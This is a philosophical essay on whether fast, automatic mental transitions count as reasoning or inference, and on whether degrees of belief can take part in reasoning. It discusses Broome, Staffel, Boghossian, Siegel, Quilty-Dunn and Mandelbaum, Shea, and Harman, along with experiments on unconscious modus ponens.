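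The student who feels surer of her exam result in the sunshine is a different case. Her confidence may feel appropriate, but it doesn't seem right by any rule, and nothing would count as working out again, from the fact that the sun is shining, that she passed. The observer in case B knows that she may have got the direction wrong, but she suspects that she saw badly, not that she drew the wrong conclusion from something she believed. In case C, a language model might give the same answer repeatedly, which looks like a steady disposition. But for Broome the answer must also seem right to whoever gives it, and we can't establish that by counting answers.

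The remaining condition is intention. In 2012, Broome required that you be able to tell one rule from another, and said that you *can* choose which to follow. In *Responses*, he goes further, saying that following a rule involves intending to follow a particular one. To have this intention, you need only pick out the rule somehow, for instance by a name such as "addition", and you needn't foresee what it will lead you to do. A traveller can likewise decide to go quickly or calmly without knowing how she will behave in every crowd.

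The verdict on Case A depends on this addition. The person who says "54" has heard a question about multiplication and means to answer it. On the phone, you had no question to answer and weren't trying to apply a rule. By the 2012 definition you may well have followed a rule, but by the later one you probably didn't. Boghossian on his way to the shoe cupboard is somewhere in between, since he has a practical problem to solve but probably doesn't intend to use modus ponens.

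### Staffel's first reply: automatic inferences are everywhere

Staffel thinks that case A is plainly reasoning, and that we draw such inferences constantly. We hear or see that one thing is true and infer another without having asked ourselves about it. If reasoning had to be intentional, we would hardly ever reason, and it would be unclear what these other inferences are.

This is not a very strong appeal to how people talk, because many people in your position would say "I didn't reason about it, I just knew". It is also not absurd for reasoning to be rare, since proofs are rare too.

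The puzzle about classification is more serious. Suppose a private detective receives the same reports you did. She writes down the possible explanations, crosses out the unlikely ones and concludes that Gottlob is lying. You reached the same conclusion, and both of you would give it up on learning that Waltraud had mixed up the dates. You could also have made the same mistakes. Anyone who says that only the detective reasoned needs to explain why it matters so much that she set out to find an answer, given these similarities.

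One possible explanation is that the detective can direct her thinking. She can decide to spend another hour on the innocent explanations, or to leave the matter until she has spoken to the restaurant. You could do the same, but only after your suspicion had formed. This difference is real, and it matters to someone who studies how people manage their own thinking, but it doesn't show that your conclusion was related to the evidence in a different way from hers.

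### Staffel's second reply: speaking and driving

Staffel's other reply is that an activity, such as speaking or driving, can be both intentional and largely automatic. We speak and drive intentionally without forming a separate intention for each word or each turn of the wheel. She suggests that we could widen our idea of an intentional activity to cover such cases, which would allow reasoning to be both automatic and intentional. She is sympathetic to this view but doesn't defend it.

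An experienced driver on her way to work intends to get there. She doesn't intend to turn the wheel by eleven degrees, yet when she does, the movement is her own doing because it is part of the journey. Broome makes a similar point about someone who chooses to run rather than walk across rough ground but couldn't say in advance how her legs will move. So we can't infer that a process is unintentional because it is automatic, as Staffel's opponents do to support their second premise.

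We can't conclude that a quick inference is intentional either. The driver also blinks, but blinking isn't part of getting to work. Her small movements of the wheel count as intentional because they serve a larger activity, so we should ask what larger activity a quick inference serves. The racegoer who hears that the favourite will not run may be deciding how to bet. If so, his new confidence in the other horses is as much a part of what he is doing as a gear change is of driving. In case A, you were chatting to a friend. The general interest people have in making sense of what they are told isn't enough to make your inference intentional. If it were, we would have to count nearly everything we see and hear as something we do intentionally.

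Skilled action also resembles quick inference in a way that Staffel doesn't use. A driver doesn't supervise each of her movements, but she is ready to correct them. If the car drifts, she steers back, and if the road is icy, she turns the wheel less. Staffel says that in case A you drew your conclusion without monitoring the application of any rule, but the driver usually steers without such monitoring too. And you were ready to correct your suspicion, as you aren't with a blink. If automatic steering is the driver's own partly because she would correct it, then your suspicion has some claim to be your own for the same reason, even though it served no larger plan.

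Staffel's replies therefore help with different cases. The comparison with driving covers quick inferences that a person makes while intentionally doing something else. She needs the first reply for spontaneous inferences, such as the one in case A.

### The deliberation regress

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue more generally that we can't do all our thinking by deliberating. They claim that deliberation is itself a voluntary activity, and that we perform all voluntary activities for reasons. Suppose nobody could do anything for a reason without first deliberating about it. You are wondering whether to take an umbrella, and you decide to look at the forecast instead of the sky because the forecast is more reliable. Since you have a reason for looking at the forecast, you must first have deliberated about how to find out whether it will rain. But you had a reason for that deliberation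 too, so you must have deliberated about whether to do it, and so on without end. You could therefore never decide whether to take the umbrella.

Since people do get as far as the umbrella, the supposition must be false. At some point, a person has to respond to a reason without deliberating, by a process that isn't voluntary. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that it doesn't help to replace the earlier deliberation with simultaneous deliberation, or with deliberation the person could have done but didn't. They conclude that these non-deliberative processes are the basic way we think and act for reasons, and that deliberation is a valuable tool we use only some of the time.

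Peter Railton makes a related argument that a person must at some point be able to treat a consideration as a reason without first reflecting that it is one. Suppose she could act for a reason only after reflecting and recognising it as a reason. If that recognition is itself an act she must perform for a reason, she would need an earlier act of recognition, and so on without end.

These arguments work against the claim that, because you hadn't deliberated, you couldn't have been responding to reasons when you suspected Gottlob. But we need a further premise to conclude that you were reasoning. Someone who sees a cat on the mat has a good reason to believe that one is there, and she needn't have inferred this from anything. The arguments also give us no way to tell which fast processes are responses to reasons. The student's confidence also rose through a fast, involuntary process, and it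 was a response to the weather. Finally, we can't use the regress to show that people reason with credences, since it would also arise for a creature that had only plain beliefs.

Broome can accept the result. He doesn't require us to deliberate before we reason, and he relies on blind rule-following to stop a similar regress in his own account. Applying modus ponens may require working out which part of a complicated sentence is the "if" part, and if you could follow a rule only by reasoning about it, you could never start. The intention he requires would cause a regress only if we had to reason our way to every intention, and we don't. For example, someone who is late can start running without first reasoning about whether to.

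Broome thinks that a being could be fully rational without reasoning. In *Responses* he defends the example of an angel whose automatic processes always keep its attitudes coherent. Boghossian had objected that the basis of the angel's beliefs would be hidden from it. Broome replies that a process can be automatic without hiding anything. When you learn that platypuses lay eggs, you automatically stop believing that they don't, and you know why you stopped. Similarly, you can say that you suspect Gottlob because of what your friend saw, even though you did nothing to produce the suspicion. So someone who accepts the intentionality argument can deny that the suspicion was an act and still regard it as rational and well founded.

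### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of this disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Broome says he will use it only for active reasoning, so case A can't refute him. Staffel doesn't claim that you set out to draw a conclusion. If they spoke of "active reasoning" and "automatic inference" instead of just "reasoning", they could agree about nearly everything that happened after the phone call. But as Staffel describes her opponents, they think that what System 1 does doesn't deserve to be called reasoning, which suggests that it lacks something important.

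One candidate is responsibility. Suppose you ring Waltraud with your suspicion, and it turns out that Gottlob was having dinner with a colleague halfway through his trip. She tells you that you jumped to conclusions. She is criticising how you thought, and the criticism makes sense even though you never meant to draw a conclusion. Nobody would criticise you that way for seeing a straight stick in water as bent. This is some reason to regard the inference as yours, but little reason to call it an act, since we also hold people responsible for things that aren't acts, such as forgetting a birthday. And Waltraud may really be blaming you for not checking before you rang, which was within your control.

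It also matters whether criticism can change the result. If Waltraud points out that people on business trips often eat with colleagues, you can see how that bears on your suspicion, and you will probably become less confident, whereas the stick will go on looking bent whatever anyone says. For most practical purposes, knowing whether criticism can change a judgement is more useful than knowing what the person intended. To decide whether to argue with someone about a snap judgement or wait for it to pass, we need to know whether they will respond to reasons against it, and whether they will do so because they see that those reasons are relevant.

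The hardest remaining question is whether the thinker drew the conclusion or only some mechanism in her did. Broome says that when your act seems right to you, you give it a "personal endorsement", even though subpersonal processes determine what seems right. But endorsing a result is not obviously the same as producing it. Suppose surgeons put a chip in a woman's head that multiplies numbers and gives her the products. Each product seems right to her, she is ready to check it, and she intends to answer the question she was asked. Some people will say that the chip did the multiplying and she only accepted its results. Others will say that the chip is now as much a part of her as the brain cells that used to supply answers like "54". Broome attributes a disposition to a person when her own constitution explains what she does, so we still have to decide whether the chip is part of her constitution.

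## Telling inference apart from association and other automatic transitions

Even if reasoning can be automatic, not every automatic change of mind is reasoning. Suppose the friend who saw Gottlob also rings Clara, another friend of Waltraud's, and Clara suspects him as quickly as you did. But Clara has watched dozens of films in which dingy restaurants go with affairs, and the words "dingy restaurant" now make her think of a cheating man, whoever is eating there. This time she comes to believe it. You seem to have inferred that Gottlob was lying, whereas in Clara one idea merely triggered another. Speed doesn't distinguish the two cases, since you both heard the same words and reached the same suspicion in the same time.

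### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian illustrates the problem with a habitually depressed man who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, routinely, "yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the man hasn't inferred anything. According to Boghossian, this is because he doesn't take his fun to be a reason for believing in the suffering. According to the *taking condition*, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. You meet this condition if you took your friend's report and the business trip story together to show that Gottlob was lying. Clara doesn't meet it, because she doesn't regard sticky tables as evidence of adultery.

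The philosophers Ludwig and Munroe give other reasons to favor the condition in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*. People often infer badly, so we can't require that the premises support the conclusion, but we can require that the person takes them to. The condition also helps to explain why inferring is something a person does, because the step depends on how she sees the evidence.

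It is hard to explain what taking is. If it is a further belief, that the premises support the conclusion, it leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. In his dialogue, a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but asks Achilles why he should accept the conclusion. In a version with wet streets, the Tortoise grants (A) that it rained and (B) that if it rained, the streets are wet, but not yet (Z) that the streets are wet. Achilles persuades him to grant (C) that if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise adds C to his premises, but still asks to be shown that the three together lead to Z. So Achilles needs a D, then an E, and never gets to Z. A belief that your premises support your conclusion is in the same position as C. If you always needed such a belief to get from premises to a conclusion, you would need another to get there from the enlarged set, and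 so on, so you would never reach the conclusion.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian avoided this by treating rule-following as a basic relation that can't be analysed further. Smithies's *Inference Without the Taking Condition* explains that Boghossian has since proposed that taking is an intuition, a conscious impression that the premises support the conclusion. Unlike a belief, an impression needs no justification. But the thinker still has to combine it with her premises, and going from "P supports Q" and "P" to "Q" looks like another inference. Boghossian replies with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. This general intention controls his stroke, apparently without any inference. Smithies answers that the player hits a backhand only because he also believes that this ball is coming to his left, and that getting from the intention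 and the belief to the stroke is a quick inference.

### Objections to the taking condition

Smithies would drop the condition, partly because it excludes inferences that people plainly make. Suppose you know from experience that your friend cancels bike rides when it rains. You hear that rain is coming and immediately know that tomorrow's ride is off, without thinking about your friend's habits. You might also go to bed wondering about the ride and wake up knowing. Boghossian could call this an intuition that your background beliefs merely caused. Smithies argues that those beliefs are also the basis of your knowledge, because you wouldn't know that the ride was off if you had only been guessing about your friend's habits.

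He also mentions a toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" She has no concept of one thing supporting another, so she can't meet the condition, yet she seems to have worked out who is there. This example is weaker than the bike ride, because she may just associate the sound of the door with her father. It would help to know whether she still says "Dada!" when the door opens while her father is sitting next to her.

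A more damaging objection is that taking doesn't separate inference from association. The depressed man might take his having fun to be evidence of suffering. This opinion and the thought of his fun might then make him believe, by mere association, that he is the King of Spain. That isn't an inference. But if the two states can produce that belief by association, they can produce a belief about suffering in the same way. He would then take his premise to support his conclusion, and believe the conclusion as a result, without having inferred it. The premises have to cause the conclusion in the right way, and philosophers don't agree on what the right way is. Smithies suspects that we may have to treat inference as a basic notion, but that wouldn't help us decide Clara's case.

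His comments on Boghossian's example are more useful in practice. The depressed man most likely believed all along that the world was full of suffering, and his fun only reminded him of it. So before asking whether someone inferred a belief, we should check that she didn't already have it. Smithies also accepts that reflective adults normally think their premises support their conclusions, in the sense that they would say so if challenged. If Clara can't defend her suspicion, that is some evidence that she didn't infer it. But a good defence is weak evidence of inference, since people also defend steps they never took, as Wason and Evans found with their four-card task.

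### Dependence on the inputs

Susanna Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people can infer without knowing what they are responding to. Suppose you are queuing at the post office and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone, her expression and the way she handles the parcels, but you couldn't name any of these. In another example, a man who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that the pizza is disgusting. Without realising it, he is responding to the salt, the greasy look, some moral arguments against meat, and the fact that someone he dislikes loves pepperoni. If the next bite were less salty and that person gave up pepperoni, he would find the pizza less disgusting.

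Siegel counts these as inferences because of *epistemic dependence*, which means that how reasonable the conclusion is depends on how reasonable the inputs are and how well they support it. The enemy's tastes are a poor reason to dislike a pizza, so the man's opinion is less reasonable because it rests partly on them. Someone might object that the man could be taking his premises to support his conclusion without knowing it. Siegel replies that if he has only a vague sense that something about the pizza justifies his verdict, this sense results from his response to the salt and grease and doesn't explain it. If he has a specific but inaccessible representation that salt and grease support the verdict, it is hard to see what this adds to his response to them.

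She doesn't define inference, but she contrasts it with other transitions. Someone might search three rooms for a passport and then come to believe that it isn't in the house, although the belief has nothing to do with the search. One sentence might bring another to mind because they rhyme. A belief that there are pelicans nearby might make you look out for pelicans and see one, but then you believe that pelican is there because you saw it. She says that people respond to a concept in association and to information in inference. Someone who associates salt with pepper will think of pepper whether they hear that the soup needs salt or that salt stops cars from skidding.

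This suggests a simple check. Suppose your friend had said that Gottlob would never set foot in a dingy restaurant. Clara would still have thought of cheating, because the words that trigger the thought would still have been there, but you would have had no reason to suspect anything. Or suppose Waltraud had never mentioned a business trip. You would have had much less reason to think that Gottlob had lied, but Clara would still have thought of cheating.

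Without a check of this kind, epistemic dependence is hard to apply. We can criticise Clara's suspicion for resting on irrelevant details only if it does rest on them, and we wanted to find out whether it does.

Hilary Kornblith's account relates more directly to what we could observe. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who criticise him in *Inferential Transitions*, say he counts a transition as inference when representational states interact on the basis of their content. Nicholas Shea writes in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that Kornblith takes flexibility to be the mark of reasoning, including in animals. An animal that reasons can respond differently to new information and adjust what it does to the context. You would have drawn a different conclusion if the woman had been Gottlob's sister, or if the restaurant had been next door to his conference.

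To use flexibility as a test, we need to vary what people hear at the start. Clara will probably drop her suspicion too if she learns afterwards that the woman was Gottlob's sister, but that shows only that she can revise the belief, not that she inferred it. Flexibility also comes in degrees. Kornblith's definition is broad, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that it fails to separate inference from other rule-governed transitions between representations, such as those in early vision.

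### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose a stricter test. They assume that thoughts are structured like sentences. The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" can be divided into meaningful parts in only certain ways, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana depicts something. A *bare inferential transition* is a move between structured thoughts that happens because their structure fits a logical rule built into the mind. If your mind has a rule that takes you from "X is a brown cow" to "X is a cow", then thinking that Bertha is a brown cow will normally make you think that Bertha is a cow. You needn't be aware of the rule or represent it anywhere in your mind. The Tortoise's regress never starts, because the rule is part of how the mind works and not another premise.

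They add a *rich inferential transition*, which the thinker is also disposed to endorse by thinking "this, *therefore* that". A radical logician who rejects modus ponens, for example, still makes the bare transition automatically, but she wouldn't endorse it. This captures much of what Boghossian wanted from his taking condition, but treats endorsement as an addition to inference instead of a requirement for it.

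Bare transitions differ from associations in what changes them. If you learned that bananas are really red and that the yellow ones you had seen were a prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But if an experiment had led you to associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun, learning that they are unrelated wouldn't remove the association. To weaken an association, you have to encounter one item repeatedly without the other (*extinction*) or build up a competing association (*counterconditioning*).

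We could tell Clara that film-makers use dingy restaurants because they are cheap to hire. She may well agree, and still think of cheating the next time somebody mentions such a place. A year of eating in dingy restaurants with happily married friends would do more to break the link. But that year would also give her good evidence that these restaurants have little to do with affairs, so if the link weakened, we couldn't tell whether the cause was evidence or extinction. The effect of a single statement is more informative. If the statement changes the transition at once, the transition probably wasn't an association.

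Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people make unconscious inferences of this kind. One of their examples is effort justification, which Aronson and Mills studied in 1959. A student who goes through a humiliating initiation ends up liking his fraternity more than a student who joins without one does. If he were only forming associations, the unpleasantness should make him like it less. They suggest that he believes he isn't stupid and that only a stupid person would suffer for a mediocre club, so he concludes that the club is excellent. They also cite a finding that the effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as it should if those people lack the first premise. This evidence fits an inference well, but the theorists reconstructed the steps from the result, and nobody observed them.

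### Experiments on unconscious modus ponens

More direct evidence comes from Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), in *Deduction without awareness*. They showed people a conditional such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" for 2.5 seconds. A second premise, such as the 3, then appeared for only 50 milliseconds, between patterns that masked it. Finally people saw a number and had to judge whether it was odd or even. They were faster when this number was the conclusion of a modus ponens argument, here 8, even when they reported that they hadn't noticed the second premise. When the hidden premise was 8, they were no faster with 3. (Going from "if 3 then 8" and "8" to "3" is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*.)

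Simple association between 3 and 8 doesn't explain this well, because associations tend to work in both directions. People had just read "3" before "8", though, and might have formed a link that ran only forwards. But if the link depended only on word order, sentences such as "a before b" and "all a with b" should have produced the same effect, and the researchers found that they didn't. Another test would be to reverse the order, as in "There is an 8 if there is a 3". If the hidden 3 still made people faster with 8, it would be hard to attribute the effect to word order.

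Reverberi, Burigo and Cherubini (2009), in *A subliminal premise can automatically trigger an elementary deductive inference*, had already found the same result for modus ponens, but not for any other type of conditional problem they tested. All three also worked on the 2012 study, so the two findings aren't independent.

It is also hard to establish that people were unaware of the hidden premise. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* criticises the common practice of concluding that people saw nothing because a test of awareness gave a non-significant result. Using stricter methods and a simpler task involving arrows, it found unconscious effects in only three of six people. In *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, pairs of pictures that people hadn't consciously seen had no effect on how fast they judged later pairs, with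 average times of 1,415 and 1,414 milliseconds. This doesn't contradict the modus ponens result, because the number task hid only the second premise and left the conditional visible. For the same reason, the number task doesn't show that a whole deduction can take place outside awareness. Being quicker to call 8 even is also very different from believing that there is an 8.

*Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (Handley, Newstead and Trippas, 2011) provides a different kind of evidence. As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the study, people read modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Some arguments were valid but had absurd conclusions, such as that a feather is heavy. This conflict made judgements of believability slower and less accurate, but hardly affected judgements of validity. It seems that people couldn't help noticing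 that the conclusion followed, even when they were supposed to ignore it. Thompson and colleagues used the same method with 112 people, and then with 224 who had to judge by either stereotypes or statistics. When the two conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity were better at judging by logic or statistics than by belief, with or without a deadline.

These results count against the idea that people always form a quick belief first and use logic only later to correct it. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, argue that people process logic and belief at the same time. But the conclusion of a modus ponens argument repeats half of the conditional, so people may be noticing the repetition rather than the logic. This is a serious possibility because Ghasemi and colleagues found that an invalid form can have the same quick effect. By contrast, *Evidence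 that logical reasoning depends on conscious processing* reports four studies suggesting that logical reasoning needs conscious thought, since people did much worse when another task occupied it. Both sets of findings may be right if modus ponens is automatic and most other logical steps are not.

### Steps that follow no logical rule

If your suspicion of Gottlob has any familiar logical form, it is that of affirming the consequent: if he were lying, someone might see him out with another woman; someone did; so he is lying. As a deduction this is invalid, but it is a reasonable way to look for the best explanation. Shea suggests that this may be why so many logic students affirm the consequent at first. (The number experiment doesn't show that people can't make such inferences automatically, because an arbitrary rule about 3s and 8s gives them nothing to explain.)

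The main objection to requiring logical rules is that most everyday conclusions don't follow from their premises by form alone, so the requirement seems to exclude most ordinary inference. One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's two replies is to supply a missing premise. To infer from an apple's being red that it is coloured, they say, you must also have the thought that if something is red, it is coloured. You then reach the conclusion by modus ponens. If you don't have that thought, you are only associating. In another case, the missing premise might be the thought that if a man who is supposedly away on business turns up in a dingy restaurant with another woman, he is probably lying.

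For uncertain inferences, their other reply is that the mind may attach probabilities to structured thoughts and compute with them while it applies its rules to the thoughts themselves. They cite work by Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg as an example, and accept that their theory depends on some account of this kind being workable. (Whether degrees of belief can enter into reasoning at all is a separate question.)

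Shea describes a case that fits neither inference by logical rule nor association. Someone may be disposed to go straight from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal", without having any general belief about whales. The disposition depends on the structure of the thought, since "x is *not* a whale" doesn't set it off, so it isn't an associative link between the concepts of whale and mammal. But no logical rule permits the step. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that any such transition will either involve a hidden premise or weaken through extinction. Until somebody tests this prediction, we have little reason to deny that the step is an inference. If we count it as one, your suspicion can also qualify without a hidden premise about businessmen and restaurants.

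### A feeling about the step

Shea proposes a *feeling of reliability*, an automatic sense that a step in thought is sound, as something between a belief that the premises support the conclusion and a bare disposition to move from one to the other. For example, here are two valid arguments about cards. If a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom; this card is green at the top; so it is red at the bottom. If a card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom; this card isn't yellow at the bottom; so it isn't blue at the top. Most people find the first argument smoother, and Shea thinks this is because it comes with a stronger feeling of reliability.

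Psychologists have found similar feelings in perception and memory. People who judge which way a cloud of dots is moving also have a sense of how likely they are to be right, and this affects whether they will pay for more information. Such feelings don't require a concept of evidence or reliability, so young children and animals could have them. Relying on them also doesn't start the Tortoise's regress, because they aren't premises and need no justification, provided that they roughly track which steps are reliable. Experience can change these feelings. For instance, philosophy students who learn that assuming there is a set for every description leads to contradictions may stop feeling that the assumption is safe.

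However, the experiments on reasoning have measured how right a *conclusion* feels, whereas Shea's proposal concerns the step that leads to it. He leaves open whether the feeling is part of what makes a step an inference. It would also be a risky test, because he thinks it depends heavily on how fluently a step comes to mind, and after dozens of films, Clara's thought of cheating comes very fluently. She may feel some hesitation where you feel none, but she may also feel quite sure of herself.

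### Processes closed to consciousness

Many scientists describe perception as unconscious inference. Some theorists hold, for example, that the visual system infers how big things are using Emmert's law, according to which an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up at the eye. Ludwig and Munroe argue that such processes only resemble inference. They mean only specialised processes that a person could never become conscious of, so they don't deny that you could have inferred something unconsciously about Gottlob.

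One argument against treating vision as inference is that every inference must belong to someone who takes the premises to support the conclusion, at least by following a suitable rule or being disposed to treat the step as correct. Emmert's law says that perceived size is proportional to visual angle multiplied by perceived distance. Small children and animals see sizes but have no concept of an angle or a product, so the perceiver can't be the one applying the law. The visual system would have to be the reasoner. But it has no goals or preferences, and we have no grounds for crediting it with a concept of distance when it can't use that concept for anything else. Even if it were a reasoner, we would need to explain how it reasons. If we explain that by a smaller reasoner inside it, we face a regress, and if we can explain it without one, we could have explained vision that way from the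 start.

Ludwig and Munroe still find it useful to describe vision as if it were inference. The description shows how the process is organised and helps predict illusions, such as the one where two equal bars look unequal because converging railway tracks make one seem further away. But Ludwig and Munroe think only the organisation has to be real, and that the visual system needn't contain premises or conclusions.

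Their last argument is the least convincing. Presumably we can also explain people's inferences through neurons that don't infer anything, and we don't conclude that people never infer. Ludwig and Munroe could reply that we have independent reasons to think people have beliefs, whereas the only evidence for inferences in the visual system is that they would explain what we see. This reply makes their case stronger for vision than for thought, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that the rule-governed processes of early vision aren't inferences. So in case B, the process that turns half a second of blur into an impression of leftward movement probably isn't inference, though the observer's step from that impression to a further conclusion may be.

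The table applies the tests to automatic processes in general.

| Test | What it requires | An automatic process passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it because of that | A conscious impression of support, or a rule she follows, leads her to the conclusion | She sees no support, or sees it but reaches the conclusion by another route |
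| Epistemic dependence (Siegel) | The conclusion is a response to information, and is only as reasonable as its basis | Changing the information changes the conclusion, even if she can't name what she responded to | A word or concept triggers the thought, whatever is said about it |
| Flexible use of content (Kornblith) | States interact because of their content, and the result varies with context | New details at the start lead to a suitably different conclusion | The same cue produces the same thought in every context |
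| Bare inferential transition (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Structured thoughts fit a logical rule built into the mind | The step works for any subject matter, and a single piece of evidence can change what she concludes | Only extinction or counterconditioning changes it, or the rule isn't a logical one |
| Feeling of reliability (Shea, who doesn't offer it as a definition) | A feeling about the step tracks how reliable steps of that kind are | The step feels sound, and the feeling weakens after such steps lead to mistakes | No feeling accompanies the step; a practised association may pass by mistake |
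| A subject who infers (Ludwig and Munroe) | The step belongs to a thinker with beliefs, goals and the relevant concepts | The person could in principle become conscious of it and treats it as correct | It takes place in a specialised system that is closed to consciousness |

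## Deciding whether degrees of belief can take part in reasoning

Philosophers designed most of these tests with outright beliefs in mind. Your suspicion of Gottlob could pass several of them even if you never had a credence of 0.05 or 0.68 in anything. So we still need to know whether a thinker can reason from or to a degree of confidence. If nobody can, the driver who sees the brake lights may have changed a credence or drawn an inference, but not both in the same step.

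### Waltraud's party

Staffel argues that people can reason with credences by comparing pairs of examples. In one pair, Waltraud wants as many as possible of her friends Franz, Hinz and Kunz to come to her birthday party. If she believes outright that Franz and Hinz are free only on Saturday and Kunz only on Friday, she picks Saturday. Now suppose she knows that each is free on just one of the two days, but isn't sure which. She is 0.7 confident that Franz is free on Saturday, 0.6 confident that Hinz is free on Saturday, and 0.7 confident that Kunz is free on Friday. Her credences about Franz and Kunz balance out, so she relies on her credence about Hinz and picks Saturday again. (In effect, she expects 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6 guests on Saturday and 1.4 on Friday.) Everyone agrees that Waltraud reasons in the first case, and Staffel thinks the second is too similar for us to deny that she reasons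 there too.

A sceptic could object that Waltraud only needed to notice which day suited Hinz better, but we can change the numbers so that the degrees matter. Suppose each friend is free on exactly one of the two days, and she is 0.9 confident that Franz is free on Saturday but only 0.6 confident that Kunz is free on Friday, and likewise 0.6 confident that Hinz is free on Friday. If she rounded these up to outright beliefs, she would count two friends for Friday and one for Saturday, and choose Friday. By her credences, she should expect 1.7 guests on Saturday and 1.3 on Friday. If she chooses Saturday, she is responding to how confident she is about each friend, and not just to which day she thinks is more likely for each.

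A credence can also be a conclusion. In another of Staffel's examples, Franz believes that Hinz, Kunz or Waltraud will be his next boss, and that only Hinz and Kunz would promote him. He becomes 2/3 confident that he will be promoted. (He must also think that the three are equally likely to get the job.)

Staffel also cites a 2001 brain-imaging study by Parsons and Osherson, which found that judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises activates different brain areas from judging whether the premises make it likely. This shows that people do the two tasks differently, but someone who had only outright beliefs, including some about what is likely, might do them differently too. The party example is better evidence, but it involves slow, deliberate planning, so it can't show that fast processes use degrees of belief.

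### Harman's argument from firmness

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave two arguments against reasoning with degrees of belief. One relies on a distinction between explicit and implicit attitudes. You believe something explicitly if your mind contains a representation of it, and implicitly if, for example, you could easily infer it. Someone with two siblings implicitly believes that she doesn't have 12,546 of them, but she can't use this as a premise until she has thought of it. Harman held that only explicit attitudes can be used in reasoning, and that degrees of belief are always implicit. He guessed that we simply accept things or don't, and that believing one thing more strongly than another amounts to finding it harder to give up. On this view, a degree of belief is a by-product of how our outright beliefs are connected, so it can't be a premise.

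Staffel accepts that only explicit attitudes can take part in reasoning, since by "explicit" she means available for immediate use. She rejects Harman's view that a degree of belief is the firmness of an outright belief, partly because of the philosopher Keith Frankish's objection that people can have a degree of belief without an outright belief. For example, someone who is 0.5 confident that a certain horse will win a five-horse race believes neither that it will win nor that it won't.

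Her own objection is that a more confident belief can be less firm. Suppose you are drawing marbles from a jar, replacing each one, without knowing how many are red and how many are black. If you have drawn 20 marbles and 19 were black, you might be 0.95 confident that a marble drawn much later will be black. If you have drawn a million and 900,000 were black, you might be 0.9 confident. If the next 20 marbles are all red, the share of black marbles in the small sample falls from 95% to 47.5%, and you stop expecting black. In the large sample it falls from 90% to 89.998%. The higher credence was much easier to change, which is the opposite of what Harman's account implies.

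These objections refute Harman's theory of credences, but they don't show that credences are explicit, and his argument could be rebuilt on a different theory. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2022), Clarke quotes Frank Ramsey's view from 1926 that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. A readiness to act doesn't look like a premise either. But Waltraud's readiness to count on Franz affects which day she chooses, so it plays a part in her reasoning even if her mind contains no separate record of the number 0.9. Either Harman's requirement allows this, in which case credences can meet it, or we have little reason to accept the requirement.

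### Harman's argument from complexity

Harman also argued that reasoning with credences would be too complicated for us even if we had them explicitly. To conditionalize on a piece of evidence, you need a credence in the hypothesis together with that evidence. To be ready for each of ten pieces of evidence to turn out true or false, you need credences for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for every hypothesis that interests you. So people can't make much use of conditionalization, and Harman concluded that they don't reason with credences.

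Staffel replies that we could reason with credences without conditionalizing. We might use shortcuts whose results are usually good enough. We also form new credences without new evidence, by working out what follows from the credences we already have, and conditionalization doesn't apply to that.

She also questions why we would have to store all the combinations in advance. The racegoer who learns that Aristotle can't win doesn't need to have considered that case beforehand. He can raise his credence in Bacon from 0.3 to 0.5 on the spot, using only the credences he already has. Even where existing credences don't settle the answer, general knowledge may help. Staffel imagines watching a Formula 1 race and being 0.8 confident that Jenson Button will finish second. She hears that he must slow down to save fuel, and her credence drops to 0.05. She had never considered that he might have to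 slow down, but she knows how many laps are left and that faster cars are behind him.

This is a good reply to the claim about storage. But while the old credences fix the new ones in the horse race, the viewer of the car race may have had no earlier conditional credence for her new one to match. If she made one up after hearing the news, conditionalization hardly constrains her. Staffel acknowledges that it is unclear whether the viewer does this or goes directly to the new credence, and points out that the viewer is reasoning from what she knows about racing either way. That seems right, but then the example supports reasoning with credences more than it supports conditionalization.

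Staffel's remaining reply is that Harman considers only conscious thought, and that Type 1 processes can handle vastly more data because they don't depend on working memory. This reply is much weaker, because the number of combinations doubles with every new piece of evidence. Thirty pieces require 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. If conscious thought could only just handle ten pieces, automatic processes with a million times its capacity could not quite handle thirty. Even if their capacity were a million times greater again, they could not handle fifty. A listener on the phone has far more than fifty beliefs that might bear on whether a fiancé is lying.

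Computing the combinations only when we need them saves storage but may not save much computation. In *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, Kinney describes exact updating by conditionalization as computationally intractable. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard even in Bayesian networks, which store probabilities compactly. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every such problem in a time that stays manageable as the problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This limit applies to fast unconscious processes as much as to slow conscious ones.

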